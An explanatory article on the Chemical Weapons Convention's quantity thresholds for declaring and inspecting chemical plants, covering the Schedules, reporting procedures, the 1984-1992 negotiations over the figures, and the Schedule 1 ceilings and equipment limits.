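# Quantity thresholds for declaration and inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention

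## What the Convention bans and what it asks industry to report

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a disarmament treaty that opened for signature in Paris in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The countries bound by it, called States Parties, agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they hold. At the end of the Cold War, the Soviet Union held 40,000 tonnes of agent and the United States 29,000, according to official figures given in Ian Kenyon's *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century* (2000). The treaty set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, receives reports from member countries and sends out inspectors.

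Many of the chemicals used in such weapons also have ordinary commercial uses, so part of the treaty deals with civilian industry. States Parties keep the right to make and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes. In return, they report on some of those chemicals every year and admit inspectors to some of the plants, depending largely on the quantities involved. A country must report a plant to the OPCW if its yearly quantity is above the declaration threshold, and inspectors may visit the plant routinely if the quantity is above the inspection threshold, which is usually higher. The thresholds range from 100 grams for laboratories that make the most dangerous agents to 200 tonnes for plants that make ordinary organic chemicals.

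### A ban defined by purpose

The ban does not depend on any of these amounts. Article II of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* treats every toxic chemical and every precursor as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, and then only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A chemical counts as toxic if its chemical effect on living things can kill people or animals, disable them temporarily or injure them permanently. A precursor is a chemical that reacts at any stage in making a toxic one. The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

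Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. Under it, a jar of sarin is a chemical weapon if its maker intends to kill with it, but a tank of phosgene is not one as long as it is used to make plastics. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* adds that the rule applies whether or not the treaty lists the chemical.

The definition also covers types and quantities because a government can easily misstate its intent. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Convention (NACWC), describes this clause as an objective element that guards against abuse of the intent element. For example, a government with hundreds of tonnes of nerve agent cannot credibly claim to keep it only for testing gas masks, because no mask-testing programme needs that much.

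The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon sets no fixed quantity and allows whatever amount the stated purpose can justify. The fixed figures are in the Verification Annex, which sets the declaration and inspection rules. Apart from a ceiling on the most dangerous chemicals, these figures determine only who must report and who is subject to inspection. A chemist who makes a few grams of poison for an attack falls below most of the reporting thresholds but still breaks the law, because Article VII requires each State Party to apply the treaty's prohibitions to people and companies through its criminal law.

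Chlorine is a clear example of a dual-use chemical, one with both peaceful and military uses. Waterworks disinfect with it and manufacturers need it for PVC. Armies released it from cylinders near Ypres in April 1915, and the OPCW investigated its suspected use at Douma, in Syria, in April 2018. Chlorine released to harm people is a chemical weapon, but chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, and no plant has to declare its output to the OPCW. *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the arms-control blog The Trench, gives two reasons: the negotiators did not believe that anyone would choose chlorine as a weapon again, and no inspection scheme could have handled world output of more than 55 million tonnes a year. The second reason would have applied even if the negotiators had expected chlorine to be used as a weapon again.

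### Three lists and a category without one

The purpose test covers chemicals that nobody has yet invented, but it gives an inspector very little to work from. Kenyon explains that verification needed named chemicals. The negotiators put these into three lists, called Schedules.

Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use that states have made as weapons or that can be turned into one in a single step, including sarin, VX, mustard gas and the toxin ricin. Schedule 2 consists mostly of precursors with a modest commercial market, such as thiodiglycol, a solvent in printing inks and the starting material for mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, that industry makes in bulk but that have served as weapons or can help to make one. The fourth category covers plants that synthesise unlisted discrete organic chemicals (roughly, any identifiable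 carbon compound), with a stricter rule for compounds that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

The Convention assigns chemicals to its three Schedules according to both their danger and their peaceful uses. The guidelines for Schedule 1 cover a chemical's toxicity, its similarity to known agents, its potential use in the last step of making one, and whether it has any real peaceful use (OPCW, 2019). The guidelines for the other two Schedules also include the scale of commercial production. Industry does not make Schedule 2 chemicals in large commercial quantities, but it may make Schedule 3 chemicals on that scale. Phosgene, a major killing agent of the First World War, is on Schedule 3, the most lightly controlled of the three, because so many factories depend on it.

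According to The Trench, Russia tends to stress the Schedules over the purpose test, and this informs its position on chlorine. The treaty offers little support for that reading, since the annex that contains the Schedules states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". States Parties can also change the lists by a simplified procedure, though they were slow to do so. The foreword to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*, in its 2022 revision, dates the first change to 2019, when three families of chemicals and one single chemical were added to Schedule 1. The additions include Novichok nerve agents, which became widely known after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and were already chemical weapons if made for use against people.

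### One firm's yearly report

A company that blends thiodiglycol into printing ink must first work out how the treaty classifies what it does with the chemical. "Production" means forming a chemical through a reaction. "Processing" means a physical step, such as formulation or purification, that leaves the chemical unchanged. "Consumption" means turning it into another chemical through a reaction. The ink company processes thiodiglycol, its supplier produces it, and a firm that reacted it into another compound would consume it. All three activities count for Schedule 2 chemicals such as thiodiglycol, but only production counts for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals. Phosgene is in Schedule 3, so a factory that buys it and converts all of it has no phosgene to declare.

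For a Schedule 2 chemical, the threshold applies to each plant, but if one plant exceeds it, the country declares the whole plant site and describes that plant within it. FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the Federation of American Scientists' online copy of the Verification Annex, defines a plant as a relatively self-contained area or building with one or more production units. A plant site is the whole works under one operational control, including the offices, repair shops, laboratories, waste treatment and warehouses that its plants share. The test covers the previous three calendar years and the next one, so a plant that stopped using thiodiglycol last year can still trigger a declaration for a while.

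The declaration gives the site's name, owner and address. For each relevant plant, it lists the main activities, the production capacity for the chemical, and whether the plant is dedicated to that work or switches between products. It also gives the total amount of the chemical that the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the past year, and describes the purpose by type of product, kind of buyer, and the countries involved in any direct export. This report on the past year is due within 90 days of the year's end. A separate forecast is due at least 60 days before the new year begins. If the company later plans additional activity, the country must declare it at least five days before it starts.

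Companies report this data to their own government rather than to the OPCW in The Hague, because the Convention binds states. Each State Party designates a government office, called a National Authority, to deal with the OPCW, and needs domestic legislation to oblige firms to supply the data. India's act took effect for the most part on 1 July 2005, eight years after the treaty did, and the text on the legal database Indian Kanoon repeats the Convention's definition of a chemical weapon almost word for word. Kenyon reports that because the United States was late in passing and applying its legislation, the OPCW had received no declaration on American civil industry two years after entry into force and had therefore inspected none of it. Firms in other countries, which were already receiving inspectors, grew less willing to continue doing so.

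The National Authority sends the declaration to the Technical Secretariat. Countries send confidential material with an official representative or through a secure electronic exchange that the Secretariat has run since 2014, according to the OPCW handbook. Other States Parties can request a list of the declared Schedule 2 sites. The list gives each site's name, location, main activities and chemicals, but under the Annex it omits tonnages and production capacities.

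### Routine and challenge inspections

If the ink plant also exceeds the inspection threshold, its site becomes eligible for routine inspection. The Secretariat chooses unpredictable dates and may inspect the site no more than twice in a calendar year. Under the rules in the FAS copy, the country receives at least 48 hours' notice before the team reaches the site. Company staff brief the inspectors for no more than three hours, after which the inspection may last up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

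The inspectors must establish that the site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals outside the rules, that the declared quantities are right, and that nobody is diverting the thiodiglycol to a forbidden use. They can follow the chemical from the delivery area through the feed lines and reaction vessels to storage and waste treatment, and they can consult records and interview staff. Company or government representatives normally take the samples and photographs at the inspectors' request. The visit concentrates on the declared plant, and access to the rest of the site depends on an agreement for that facility or on negotiation. A government escort accompanies the team. In its guidance, NACWC tells Indian escort officers to protect the firm's confidential information and to clear up any doubts the inspectors have. The team writes a confidential report within ten days. If doubts remain that the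 country cannot resolve, the head of the Secretariat takes them to the Executive Council, a body of 41 States Parties.

Routine inspections are cooperative. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes them as non-investigative checks on the contents of declarations. Challenge inspections are prompted by suspected non-compliance. Any State Party can request one at any place in another State Party, declared or undeclared, with no quantity threshold, and the country concerned cannot refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote to proceed.

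The inspected country can still delay and limit the inspection. It may learn the location only 12 hours before the team lands, but according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, it may then take up to 108 hours to grant access inside the perimeter. It may also cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to listed chemicals and their breakdown products, provided that it makes every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way. No State Party used the procedure in the treaty's early years, even when one government had openly accused another of a breach, and some officials and analysts feared that it would lose its deterrent effect through disuse. The lack of challenge inspections makes the thresholds more important, because they determine where inspectors routinely go.

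### Why the treaty counts quantities

The purpose test does not require a quantity threshold. In principle the treaty could have required every holder of a listed chemical to report, but there would have been too few people to read the reports or visit the sites. Kenyon writes that the negotiators did not want an oversized bureaucracy, which other international organisations were then being criticised for, and the treaty accordingly limits the OPCW's staff to the minimum needed for its duties. They also saw little sense in collecting large volumes of data that brought no real benefit.

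Companies also wanted a limit, because information about a plant's output, processes and customers is valuable to competitors. The scheme could not work without industry's consent. Industry leaders supported the Convention from early on, partly because they did not want the public to associate them with chemical weapons, but they needed assurances about confidential information. Article VIII, in the OPCW text, restricts the organisation to the data it needs and the least intrusive methods that will work. A threshold helps protect confidential information by exempting smaller users from disclosure altogether. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the Annex also lets a plant report its output as a broad range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Kenyon describes this option as open to every plant outside Schedule 1, but a Schedule 2 site has to report a total.

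There are also many small operators, including chemical firms with a handful of employees, some of which do very sophisticated work, and research laboratories that handle tiny amounts of toxic chemicals. The Annex exempts laboratories from both declaration and inspection if they make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. Without a cut-off like this, inspectors could spend years visiting university laboratories and not reach the plants that could produce chemical weapons on a large scale.

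Outsiders can also check quantities. An inspector cannot see what a tank of thiodiglycol is for, but can compare purchases, stocks and sales and notice when several tonnes are missing. Checking quantities suits a treaty written with national stockpiles of thousands of tonnes in mind, but works much less well for small-scale production. The OPCW accepts that chemical weapons could come from purpose-built laboratories or even people's homes, and for those cases the Convention relies on each country's criminal law, police and controls on the sale of chemicals.

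## How the thresholds were bargained over, 1984 to 1992

About 40 states negotiated the Convention, including its quantity thresholds, by consensus in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva. In April 1984 the American vice president, George Bush, presented a draft treaty there. The Soviet Union dismissed it immediately, but it became the basis of the talks, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. Delegates called the working version the "rolling text". They put square brackets around disputed wording and typed dots where a number was missing. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1989) uses both in its definition of a chemical weapons factory. The definition covers plants that make any chemical with no permitted use above "... kilograms per year" and exempts plants whose yearly capacity is less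 than "[1,000-2,000] kilograms".

Thomas Bernauer described the bargaining over such gaps in a 1990 guide for UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Sweden had proposed in 1985 that the treaty sort chemicals into three groups by risk, and by 1990 the Conference had adopted the basic idea and agreed on the three lists in outline. The United States and the Soviet Union had also agreed between themselves on some of the gram and kilogram limits for Schedule 1. But the delegates had not agreed on any tonnages for Schedules 2 and 3, which were harder because ordinary factories make and use those chemicals.

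### Military significance as the measure

Several Western governments argued that the thresholds should correspond to a "militarily significant quantity". They reasoned that a country is secure if it can be sure that no other party is secretly making enough chemical weapons to matter militarily. In their view, a few grams of nerve agent from a small laboratory could not threaten a state, so verification did not need to detect them.

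The United States proposed figures on 5 February 1988 in *Thresholds for monitoring chemical activities not prohibited by a convention* (CD/802; Conference on Disarmament, 1988). For Schedule 2, a plant could make up to 1 tonne a year without declaring it. Between 1 and 10 tonnes, its government would make an annual declaration. Above 10 tonnes, inspectors would also visit at least once a year to compare the raw materials used with the products made. The plant's capacity, among other things, would determine how often they returned and whether the plant needed continuous monitoring. Above 100 tonnes, the United States wanted even closer checks, because diverting that much of a Schedule 2 chemical could give a country a militarily significant capability.

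For Schedule 3, the paper had only one threshold, 30 tonnes a year. Countries would have to include any plant above it in their annual declarations, so that the new organisation could track where the chemical was made and where it went. At this stage the draft treaty did not provide for routine inspection of Schedule 3 plants.

Of these four figures, only the 100 tonnes comes directly from the military criterion. The two lower Schedule 2 thresholds, 10 tonnes and 1 tonne, could include safety margins of ten and a hundred. A margin makes sense because inspectors want to notice a diversion before it becomes dangerous, and several plants could contribute to one. But UNIDIR, which sets out the American scheme tier by tier, reports no calculation that leads to 1 and 10 tonnes rather than, for example, 3 and 20. They look like they were simply round numbers. The Americans argued for the 30-tonne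 threshold on the grounds that smaller amounts posed a comparatively low risk to the treaty, which is a reason to have a threshold but would have supported 20 or 50 tonnes equally well.

### Effectiveness as the measure

East Germany had attacked the military criterion before the American paper appeared. The Conference numbered its working papers in sequence, and the East German paper is number 166, while the American one is number 186. West Germany had already used the criterion in number 159, so East Germany was objecting to reasoning already in circulation, not to the American tonnages.

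East Germany objected that states had no agreed meaning for "militarily significant quantity" and would find it hard to agree on one. It argued that the quantity depended as much on the aim of an operation and the theatre of war as on the properties of the agent. Contaminating one airfield takes far less agent than supporting an offensive along a whole front. East Germany also rejected the idea that verification should wait until a plant could make a militarily significant quantity within one year. UNIDIR notes the related problem that several small plants could each stay below the threshold but together exceed it.

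France defined a militarily significant quantity as what an army would need to sustain chemical retaliation for three days in one theatre. It put this at around 4,000 tonnes of agent for the United States and the Soviet Union and 1,000 tonnes for other countries. France was arguing for a plan that would let countries hold a reserve of chemical weapons while the superpowers destroyed their much larger stockpiles, so it had no reason to choose a figure that suited factory inspections. Japan thought that each agent needed its own minimum. The Conference never agreed on a figure.

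East Germany proposed basing each precursor's threshold on the agent made from it. Negotiators would take one tonne of the most effective chemical on Schedule 1 as a yardstick and compare the other agents with it. A precursor's threshold would be the quantity that goes into the relevant amount of agent, so precursors that contribute more of the final molecule's weight would have higher thresholds. The American scheme applied the same tonnages to every chemical on the list. The other countries of the Socialist Group, the Soviet bloc's caucus in the Conference, supported East Germany's approach.

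This method was attractive because it based thresholds on chemistry, on which the two blocs could agree, instead of on a war scenario. The starting point of one tonne of agent was still arbitrary, and UNIDIR gives no East German reason for choosing it over a tenth of a tonne or ten tonnes. The method would also have been hard to apply to Schedule 2, which already included a family of phosphorus compounds that share one structural feature, too many to list a separate threshold for each. A small firm would have had to calculate its own threshold before it knew whether it had anything to declare.

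### What one tonne of mustard agent implies

The two methods differed widely for thiodiglycol, the ink solvent. Each molecule of thiodiglycol can supply one molecule of mustard agent. Their relative masses are about 122 and 159, so making one tonne of mustard agent takes about 0.77 tonnes of thiodiglycol at full yield. Any real process loses some material and needs more.

On the simplest reading of the East German method, the threshold for thiodiglycol would have been about 0.77 tonnes. It might have been higher, because mustard agent is much less lethal than a nerve agent such as VX. If the comparison between agents had allowed for this, the method would have started from more than one tonne of mustard.

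The American reporting threshold of 1 tonne of thiodiglycol corresponds to about 1.3 tonnes of mustard agent. The American and East German methods therefore give nearly the same quantity for this chemical, although one started from battlefield needs and the other from molecular weights. Under the American scheme, however, a plant with just over 1 tonne only had to report it. Inspections began above 10 tonnes, which corresponds to 13 tonnes of agent. If East Germany had wanted inspections to begin at its own threshold, they would have begun at about a thirteenth of the American quantity.

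The 100-tonne threshold corresponds to about 130 tonnes of mustard agent, an eighth of the lower French figure and a thirtieth of the higher one. The United States and France, allies with access to much the same military knowledge, thus disagreed widely about what quantity was significant. By the French standard, the American thresholds were very cautious. A plant that diverted 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year would need about 77 years to supply 1,000 tonnes of agent.

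The answer is different for a terrorist group than for an army. An undeclared tonne of thiodiglycol is negligible compared with the French figures, but it could make 1.3 tonnes of mustard agent, far more than anyone would need to attack a crowd. The American criterion deliberately excluded this case because it covered only threats to the security of states.

### Lower bids and the chemical industry

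By 1990 delegates were considering three thresholds at which a country would have to give details of a Schedule 2 plant: 10, 100 and 1,000 kilograms. The highest equals the American figure of one tonne. In the thiodiglycol example, the lowest would have covered a plant with enough of the chemical to make 13 kilograms of mustard agent. UNIDIR does not name the states behind the two lower figures or give their reasons. Delegates had not decided whether the same threshold should apply to the precursors and to a second, still tentative part of the Schedule, for highly toxic chemicals that nobody was using as weapons at the time.

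For Schedule 3, an informal paper of March 1987 suggested a threshold of either 50 or 500 tonnes for phosgene, cyanogen chloride and other chemicals that could serve directly as weapons, and either 5 or 50 tonnes for precursors. The actual poisons may have been given the higher limit because an army would need far more phosgene than nerve agent for the same effect, so a small amount of a nerve-agent precursor matters more than a small amount of phosgene. The large volume of phosgene in industry may also have played a part. Another proposal set no numerical threshold and would have required notice from any plant that planned to make, process or consume a Schedule 3 chemical "on an industrial scale".

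Western chemical companies became closely involved in the talks around 1986–87. The thresholds mattered a great deal to them because figures that were too low would extend inspections from large plants to small research laboratories. That would put more confidential information at risk and raise costs for the firms, governments and the new organisation.

The military criterion suited these companies because it led to high thresholds and left laboratories alone. But a government that cared only about armies would have arrived at high thresholds without any lobbying, so it is hard to tell how much industry influenced the American paper.

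Argentina, Brazil and India, which were developing their own chemical industries, repeatedly raised concerns about confidentiality, as Western countries did. Sweden and others thought these concerns exaggerated, since the treaty could limit inspectors to the information they needed. Concerns about cost were harder to dismiss. Some estimates put the new organisation's cost at several hundred million dollars a year, and Venezuela warned that the expense of a complex inspection system might discourage countries from joining.

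### Counting the plants and rehearsing the inspections

Negotiators could not judge the proposed thresholds without knowing how many plants exceeded each one. A British paper to the Conference on Disarmament in the mid-1980s recorded that delegations had already been invited to supply figures on their industries' output of key precursors. The Soviet Union proposed a multilateral exchange of data in February 1988, and West Germany followed in April with a list of what each country should disclose before signing.

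The West German list, which the Conference on Disarmament reproduces in full, asked each country for the number of plants that produced, processed or consumed listed chemicals "above thresholds to be determined". West Germany wanted this number to estimate how many inspections the treaty would require, how large the inspectorate should be and roughly what it would cost. But the delegates needed those same estimates to choose the thresholds. The solution was to compare several trial thresholds, which required detailed production data and not just a count of plants.

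The data could also lead negotiators to move a chemical from one list to another. If industry turned out to make a key precursor in enormous quantities, they might have to put it on Schedule 3, because inspecting every plant under the stricter Schedule 2 rules would exhaust the organisation's resources. Choosing the list was therefore also a way to set the threshold. Under the American scheme, moving a precursor from Schedule 2 to Schedule 3 would have raised its reporting threshold from 1 tonne to 30 without any argument about tonnages.

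Governments also held trial inspections at home. The Soviet Union formally proposed such trials in February 1988, and the Conference on Disarmament drew up guidelines that year. UNIDIR lists 18 countries that reported results, among them both superpowers, both German states, Brazil and Japan. India announced that it had held a trial as well. Most of the trials took place at plants that made or used Schedule 2 chemicals. West Germany's report to the Conference (1989) describes a trial on 9 February 1989 at a multi-purpose plant, one that switches between products. The American trial ran from 21 to 23 February at a private company's plant. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it aimed to develop a routine that would give other countries confidence without seriously disrupting civilian industry.

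The trials taught the delegates about procedure, but none of the main results that UNIDIR reports concerns a tonnage. The boundaries of the inspected facility were sometimes unclear, especially in multi-purpose plants. The model agreements meant to govern each visit needed revision. Inspectors who audited a company's records might need fewer chemical samples.

The trial inspections mattered for the thresholds indirectly, by showing how much work a visit involved. Delegates were then considering one to five inspections a year for each Schedule 2 plant, so every thousand plants above the inspection threshold would have meant 1,000 to 5,000 inspections a year. A low threshold would have required more inspections than any inspectorate that governments were likely to pay for could carry out. The trials also got companies used to the idea of inspection. West German firms had dealt with international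 inspectors since 1956 under an older European defence treaty, but such visits were new to industry almost everywhere else.

### From the rolling text to the treaty

The final bargaining ran from 1990 to the summer of 1992, when larger disputes took up most of the political attention. The Federation of American Scientists' chronology lists a June 1990 American-Soviet agreement on destroying stockpiles. In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan made a joint proposal on challenge inspections, and the United States then made its own proposal on inspecting declared facilities. Australia presented a compromise draft of the whole treaty in March 1992. The chronology has no entry for any industrial threshold.

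On 22 June 1992 Adolf Ritter von Wagner, the German chairman of the negotiating committee, released a complete text, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992). It combined compromises the delegates had already reached with his own wording on major issues that were still open. He offered a package of changes on 7 August. By the time 130 countries signed the treaty in Paris the following January, every threshold that had been left blank had a number.

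| What the figure decides | Position by 1990 | Treaty as signed in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of a Schedule 2 plant | Bids of 10, 100 and 1,000 kg | 1 tonne for precursors; 100 kg or 1 kg for a few toxic chemicals |
| Routine inspection of a Schedule 2 plant | American bid of 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes for precursors; 1 tonne or 10 kg for the toxic chemicals |
| Closer checks at large Schedule 2 plants | American bid of 100 tonnes | No such tier |
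| Declaration of a Schedule 3 plant | American bid of 30 tonnes; others from 5 to 500 tonnes | 30 tonnes |
| Routine inspection of a Schedule 3 plant | No routine inspections planned | 200 tonnes |
| Exemption from the definition of a weapons factory | Yearly capacity below 1 to 2 tonnes | Yearly capacity below 1 tonne |

The American figures did best. The 1- and 10-tonne thresholds became the rule for Schedule 2 precursors, including thiodiglycol, and the 30-tonne threshold became the declaration threshold for Schedule 3. The United States lost only its upper tier, a special regime above 100 tonnes, which was the only figure taken directly from the military criterion. The 1- and 10-tonne figures were the least explained.

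East Germany ceased to exist in October 1990, and the treaty did not adopt its individually calculated thresholds. The treaty does contain something like the principle behind them, since more dangerous chemicals have smaller thresholds, as they would have had under a scale of effectiveness. The toxic chemicals on Schedule 2 have much lower thresholds than the precursors, and the lowest, 1 kilogram, applies to the incapacitating agent BZ, which was still on Schedule 1 in 1990. However, there is no sign that anyone calculated the figures from such a scale. In all three tiers the inspection threshold is exactly ten times the declaration threshold, the same ratio as in the American paper, and calculations based on molecular weights would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

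The inspection threshold for Schedule 3 has the least documented origin. None of the proposals in UNIDIR's account is for 200 tonnes, and in 1990 most delegates had no reason to propose a threshold because they thought world production of these chemicals was too large for systematic inspections. Australia had suggested occasional spot checks, and West Germany and Britain had suggested short visits to a wider range of plants, but the Conference had accepted neither suggestion. Once it decided to inspect Schedule 3 plants after all, it needed a threshold well above 30 tonnes to keep the number of sites manageable, but this doesn't explain why it chose 200 tonnes instead of 100 or 300.

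The proposals of the late 1980s for Schedule 3 applied to plants that produced or consumed a listed chemical, but the treaty applies only to plants that produce one. This change in wording may have mattered as much as any of the thresholds. It exempts factories that buy all their phosgene. Under the American proposal of 1988, any such factory that used more than 30 tonnes a year would have had to declare it.

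### How a threshold can change

According to UNIDIR, negotiators generally recognized that no abstract criterion or formula could settle the thresholds, that practical experience would have to play a part, and that states might need to amend the figures later. Article XV of the treaty provides two ways to do this.

The Convention is very difficult to amend by the ordinary procedure. A third of the States Parties must support holding a special conference, where a majority of all States Parties must vote in favour and none may vote against. Every country that voted for the amendment must ratify it before it takes effect. The thresholds, however, are in the Verification Annex, and a simpler procedure applies to changes to the annexes that concern only "matters of an administrative or technical nature".

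Under the simpler procedure, which requires no ratification by national parliaments, any State Party can send a proposal to the Director-General, the head of the Technical Secretariat, who has 60 days to assess its consequences. The Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend that the States Parties adopt or reject it. If the Council recommends adoption and no State Party objects within another 90 days, the change passes and normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. If any State Party objects, the full Conference of the States Parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.

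Governments could disagree about whether a new tonnage counts as a technical change. Cutting the thiodiglycol threshold from 1 tonne to 100 kilograms would alter one number in an annex, but it would bring new companies under the reporting rules and could raise the cost of the system. A government that opposed the cut could claim that it was political and required a full amendment. The Executive Council considers that question first, and the Conference decides it if the dispute continues.

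States have used the simpler procedure, but not to change the production thresholds for Schedule 2 or Schedule 3, which have stayed the same since 1993. The OPCW's edition of the treaty notes an addition to the Verification Annex that took effect on 31 October 1999. It covers saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1 that laboratories use in diagnostic tests. Countries normally have to announce a transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical 30 days ahead, but the addition lifts that waiting period for medical or diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin. The additions to Schedule 1 that states approved in 2019 changed which chemicals the treaty lists but did not change any tonnages. A plant that uses thiodiglycol still becomes declarable at 1 tonne and inspectable at 10, as the United States proposed in February 1988.

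## Schedule 1: limits in grams, kilograms and one tonne

The strictest quantity rules apply to Schedule 1, the list that includes sarin, mustard gas and ricin. For these chemicals the treaty sets ceilings as well as declaration thresholds. A country that exceeds a ceiling is in breach, even if it declares the full amount and has only peaceful purposes. A company that passes a threshold for any other chemical has to report it and may be inspected, but the treaty does not limit how much it can make.

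Part VI of the Verification Annex, in the copy on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets four conditions, all of which a country must meet. It may make, hold or use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes (testing gas masks and other defences). This list excludes industry and farming, which are legitimate purposes for other toxic chemicals. The types and quantities must be "strictly limited" to what the purpose justifies. The country may never have more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, or acquire more than 1 tonne in any year.

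The two one-tonne limits cover different cases. A country that made 900 kilograms a year and used none of it would stay within the yearly limit but exceed the holding limit in the second year. A country that made 3 tonnes a year in small lots, using up each lot before starting the next, would exceed the yearly limit without ever holding a tonne. Imports and withdrawals from old weapons stocks also count towards the yearly total. The withdrawals mattered to countries that still had stockpiles to destroy. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the American government's commentary on the treaty, a country could take up to a tonne out of its declared stocks for permitted purposes.

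### Four kinds of site

The treaty also restricts where a country may make these chemicals. Each country may have only one main site, called the "single small-scale facility". The treaty allows three exceptions for smaller quantities.

| Site | Number per country | Purposes | Yearly production | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | One | All four | Up to the national ceiling of 1 tonne | Yes |
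| Protective facility | One | Protective only | Up to 10 kg | Yes |
| Research, medical or pharmaceutical facility | No fixed limit | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | More than 100 g, up to 10 kg | Yes |
| Laboratory | No fixed limit | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g | No |

Governments must approve the first three kinds of site and declare them to the OPCW. Laboratories below 100 grams need neither approval under the treaty nor a declaration. (Read literally, the text leaves out a laboratory that makes exactly 100 grams, since one rule begins above that figure and the other ends below it.)

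The exemption for small-scale research does not cover defence work. A university chemist can make 50 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical for research without declaring it to the OPCW, but a military laboratory must make even a single gram for testing a mask filter at one of the country's two approved sites for protective work.

The national ceiling of one tonne applies to all these sites together, so a hundred facilities that each made 10 kilograms would reach it. The OPCW can't include the small laboratories when it checks the total, because it receives no figures from them. This makes little difference, since it would take more than 10,000 such laboratories to make a tonne.

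Declarations for the small-scale facility are much more detailed than those for an ordinary chemical plant. At least 180 days before a new one opens, the government must send the Technical Secretariat its exact location, an inventory of its equipment and detailed diagrams. Any change requires the same notice. Each yearly report covers the methods of production, the listed precursors used, and the quantity, recipient and purpose of every shipment. It also gives the stock at the end of the year and the largest stock at any time during the year, because a country could exceed the holding limit and be back under it by the end of the year.

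Schedule 1 has no separate inspection threshold. Every declared facility is subject to inspection and monitoring with on-site instruments, and the country must conclude an agreement with the OPCW on the procedures. The number and length of inspections depend on the chemicals, the facility and its work. At the small-scale facility, inspectors mainly check that the declared quantities are correct and that the total does not exceed one tonne. At the 10-kilogram facilities, they also check that the site makes no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, that the amounts fit the stated need, and that nobody diverts any of the product.

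The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site explains that laboratories are exempt because routine verification of such small amounts is unfeasible, and notes that a State Party with suspicions can still request a challenge inspection. Even 100 grams can be dangerous, so the threshold is not a safety limit. In the 1980s negotiators called a chemical "super-toxic" if its median lethal dose, injected under the skin, was 0.5 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight. For a person of 70 kilograms that is 35 milligrams, and 100 grams contains more than 2,800 such doses, though no attack would spread them so efficiently.

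### A limit on equipment

Almost all the Convention's thresholds are based on the amount a plant makes or uses in a year, but the small-scale facility also has limits on its equipment. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The production lines must not be set up for continuous operation, so staff have to work in batches, filling a vessel, letting the reaction run and emptying it before they start again.

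Negotiators arrived at this rule because they couldn't agree on how to define a plant's capacity. UNIDIR describes a proposed formula based on the most a plant could practically make in a year with a given process. The issue stayed unsettled for several years, partly because one definition might not suit every part of the treaty. For the small-scale facility, delegates avoided the problem by specifying the volume of its vessels and how they operate.

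Vessel limits are easier to check than output. An inspector can measure a vessel in an afternoon, and the measurement remains valid until the facility replaces the vessel, which requires 180 days' notice. A yearly production figure depends on records that the facility's own staff keep. Inspectors therefore check the vessel limits during the initial inspection.

The volume limit works only if continuous operation is also banned. A continuous reactor takes in raw materials and discharges product without stopping, so even a small one can make a large amount if it runs for long enough. This has become more relevant as industry has adopted small continuous reactors. According to the American commentary, both rules are meant to restrict large-scale production so that a significant breach would be difficult in practice.

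The equipment limit does not by itself keep a facility below a tonne. If a fifth of the mixture in each vessel became product, and the product weighed a kilogram per litre, one round of batches in 500 litres of vessels would yield 100 kilograms. Ten rounds would reach the national ceiling, and a facility that ran one round a week would make about 5 tonnes a year, so inspectors still need to check the accounts. The equipment limit does restrict how far a country could exceed the ceiling. At 5 tonnes a year, it would take 200 years to make the 1,000 tonnes that France once considered militarily significant for a country other than the superpowers.

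Vessels of 5 litres or less don't count towards the 500-litre limit, and the treaty doesn't limit their number. A facility at the limit could therefore double its total volume by adding a hundred 5-litre vessels, although they would be conspicuous in the inventory.

A site built to make nerve agent would normally be a chemical weapons production facility, which a country must destroy. The treaty's definition of such facilities, which NACWC reproduces, therefore exempts the single small-scale facility by name. The Conference on Disarmament's draft of February 1989 already contained a similar exemption.

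### How negotiators settled the numbers

Both superpowers supported the one-tonne ceiling before the rolling text existed. According to a Soviet text of 1984 in the Marxists Internet Archive's *To Ban Chemical Weapons*, the Soviet draft of 1982 limited each country to one tonne for all permitted purposes and to one specialised facility, which would make monitoring easier. The United States (1983) also proposed one tonne and a single facility, but only for protective work. The treaty has the wider Soviet scope. Neither document explains why the limit should be one tonne. The Soviet draft took account of earlier talks between the two countries, so the figure may have come from those talks.

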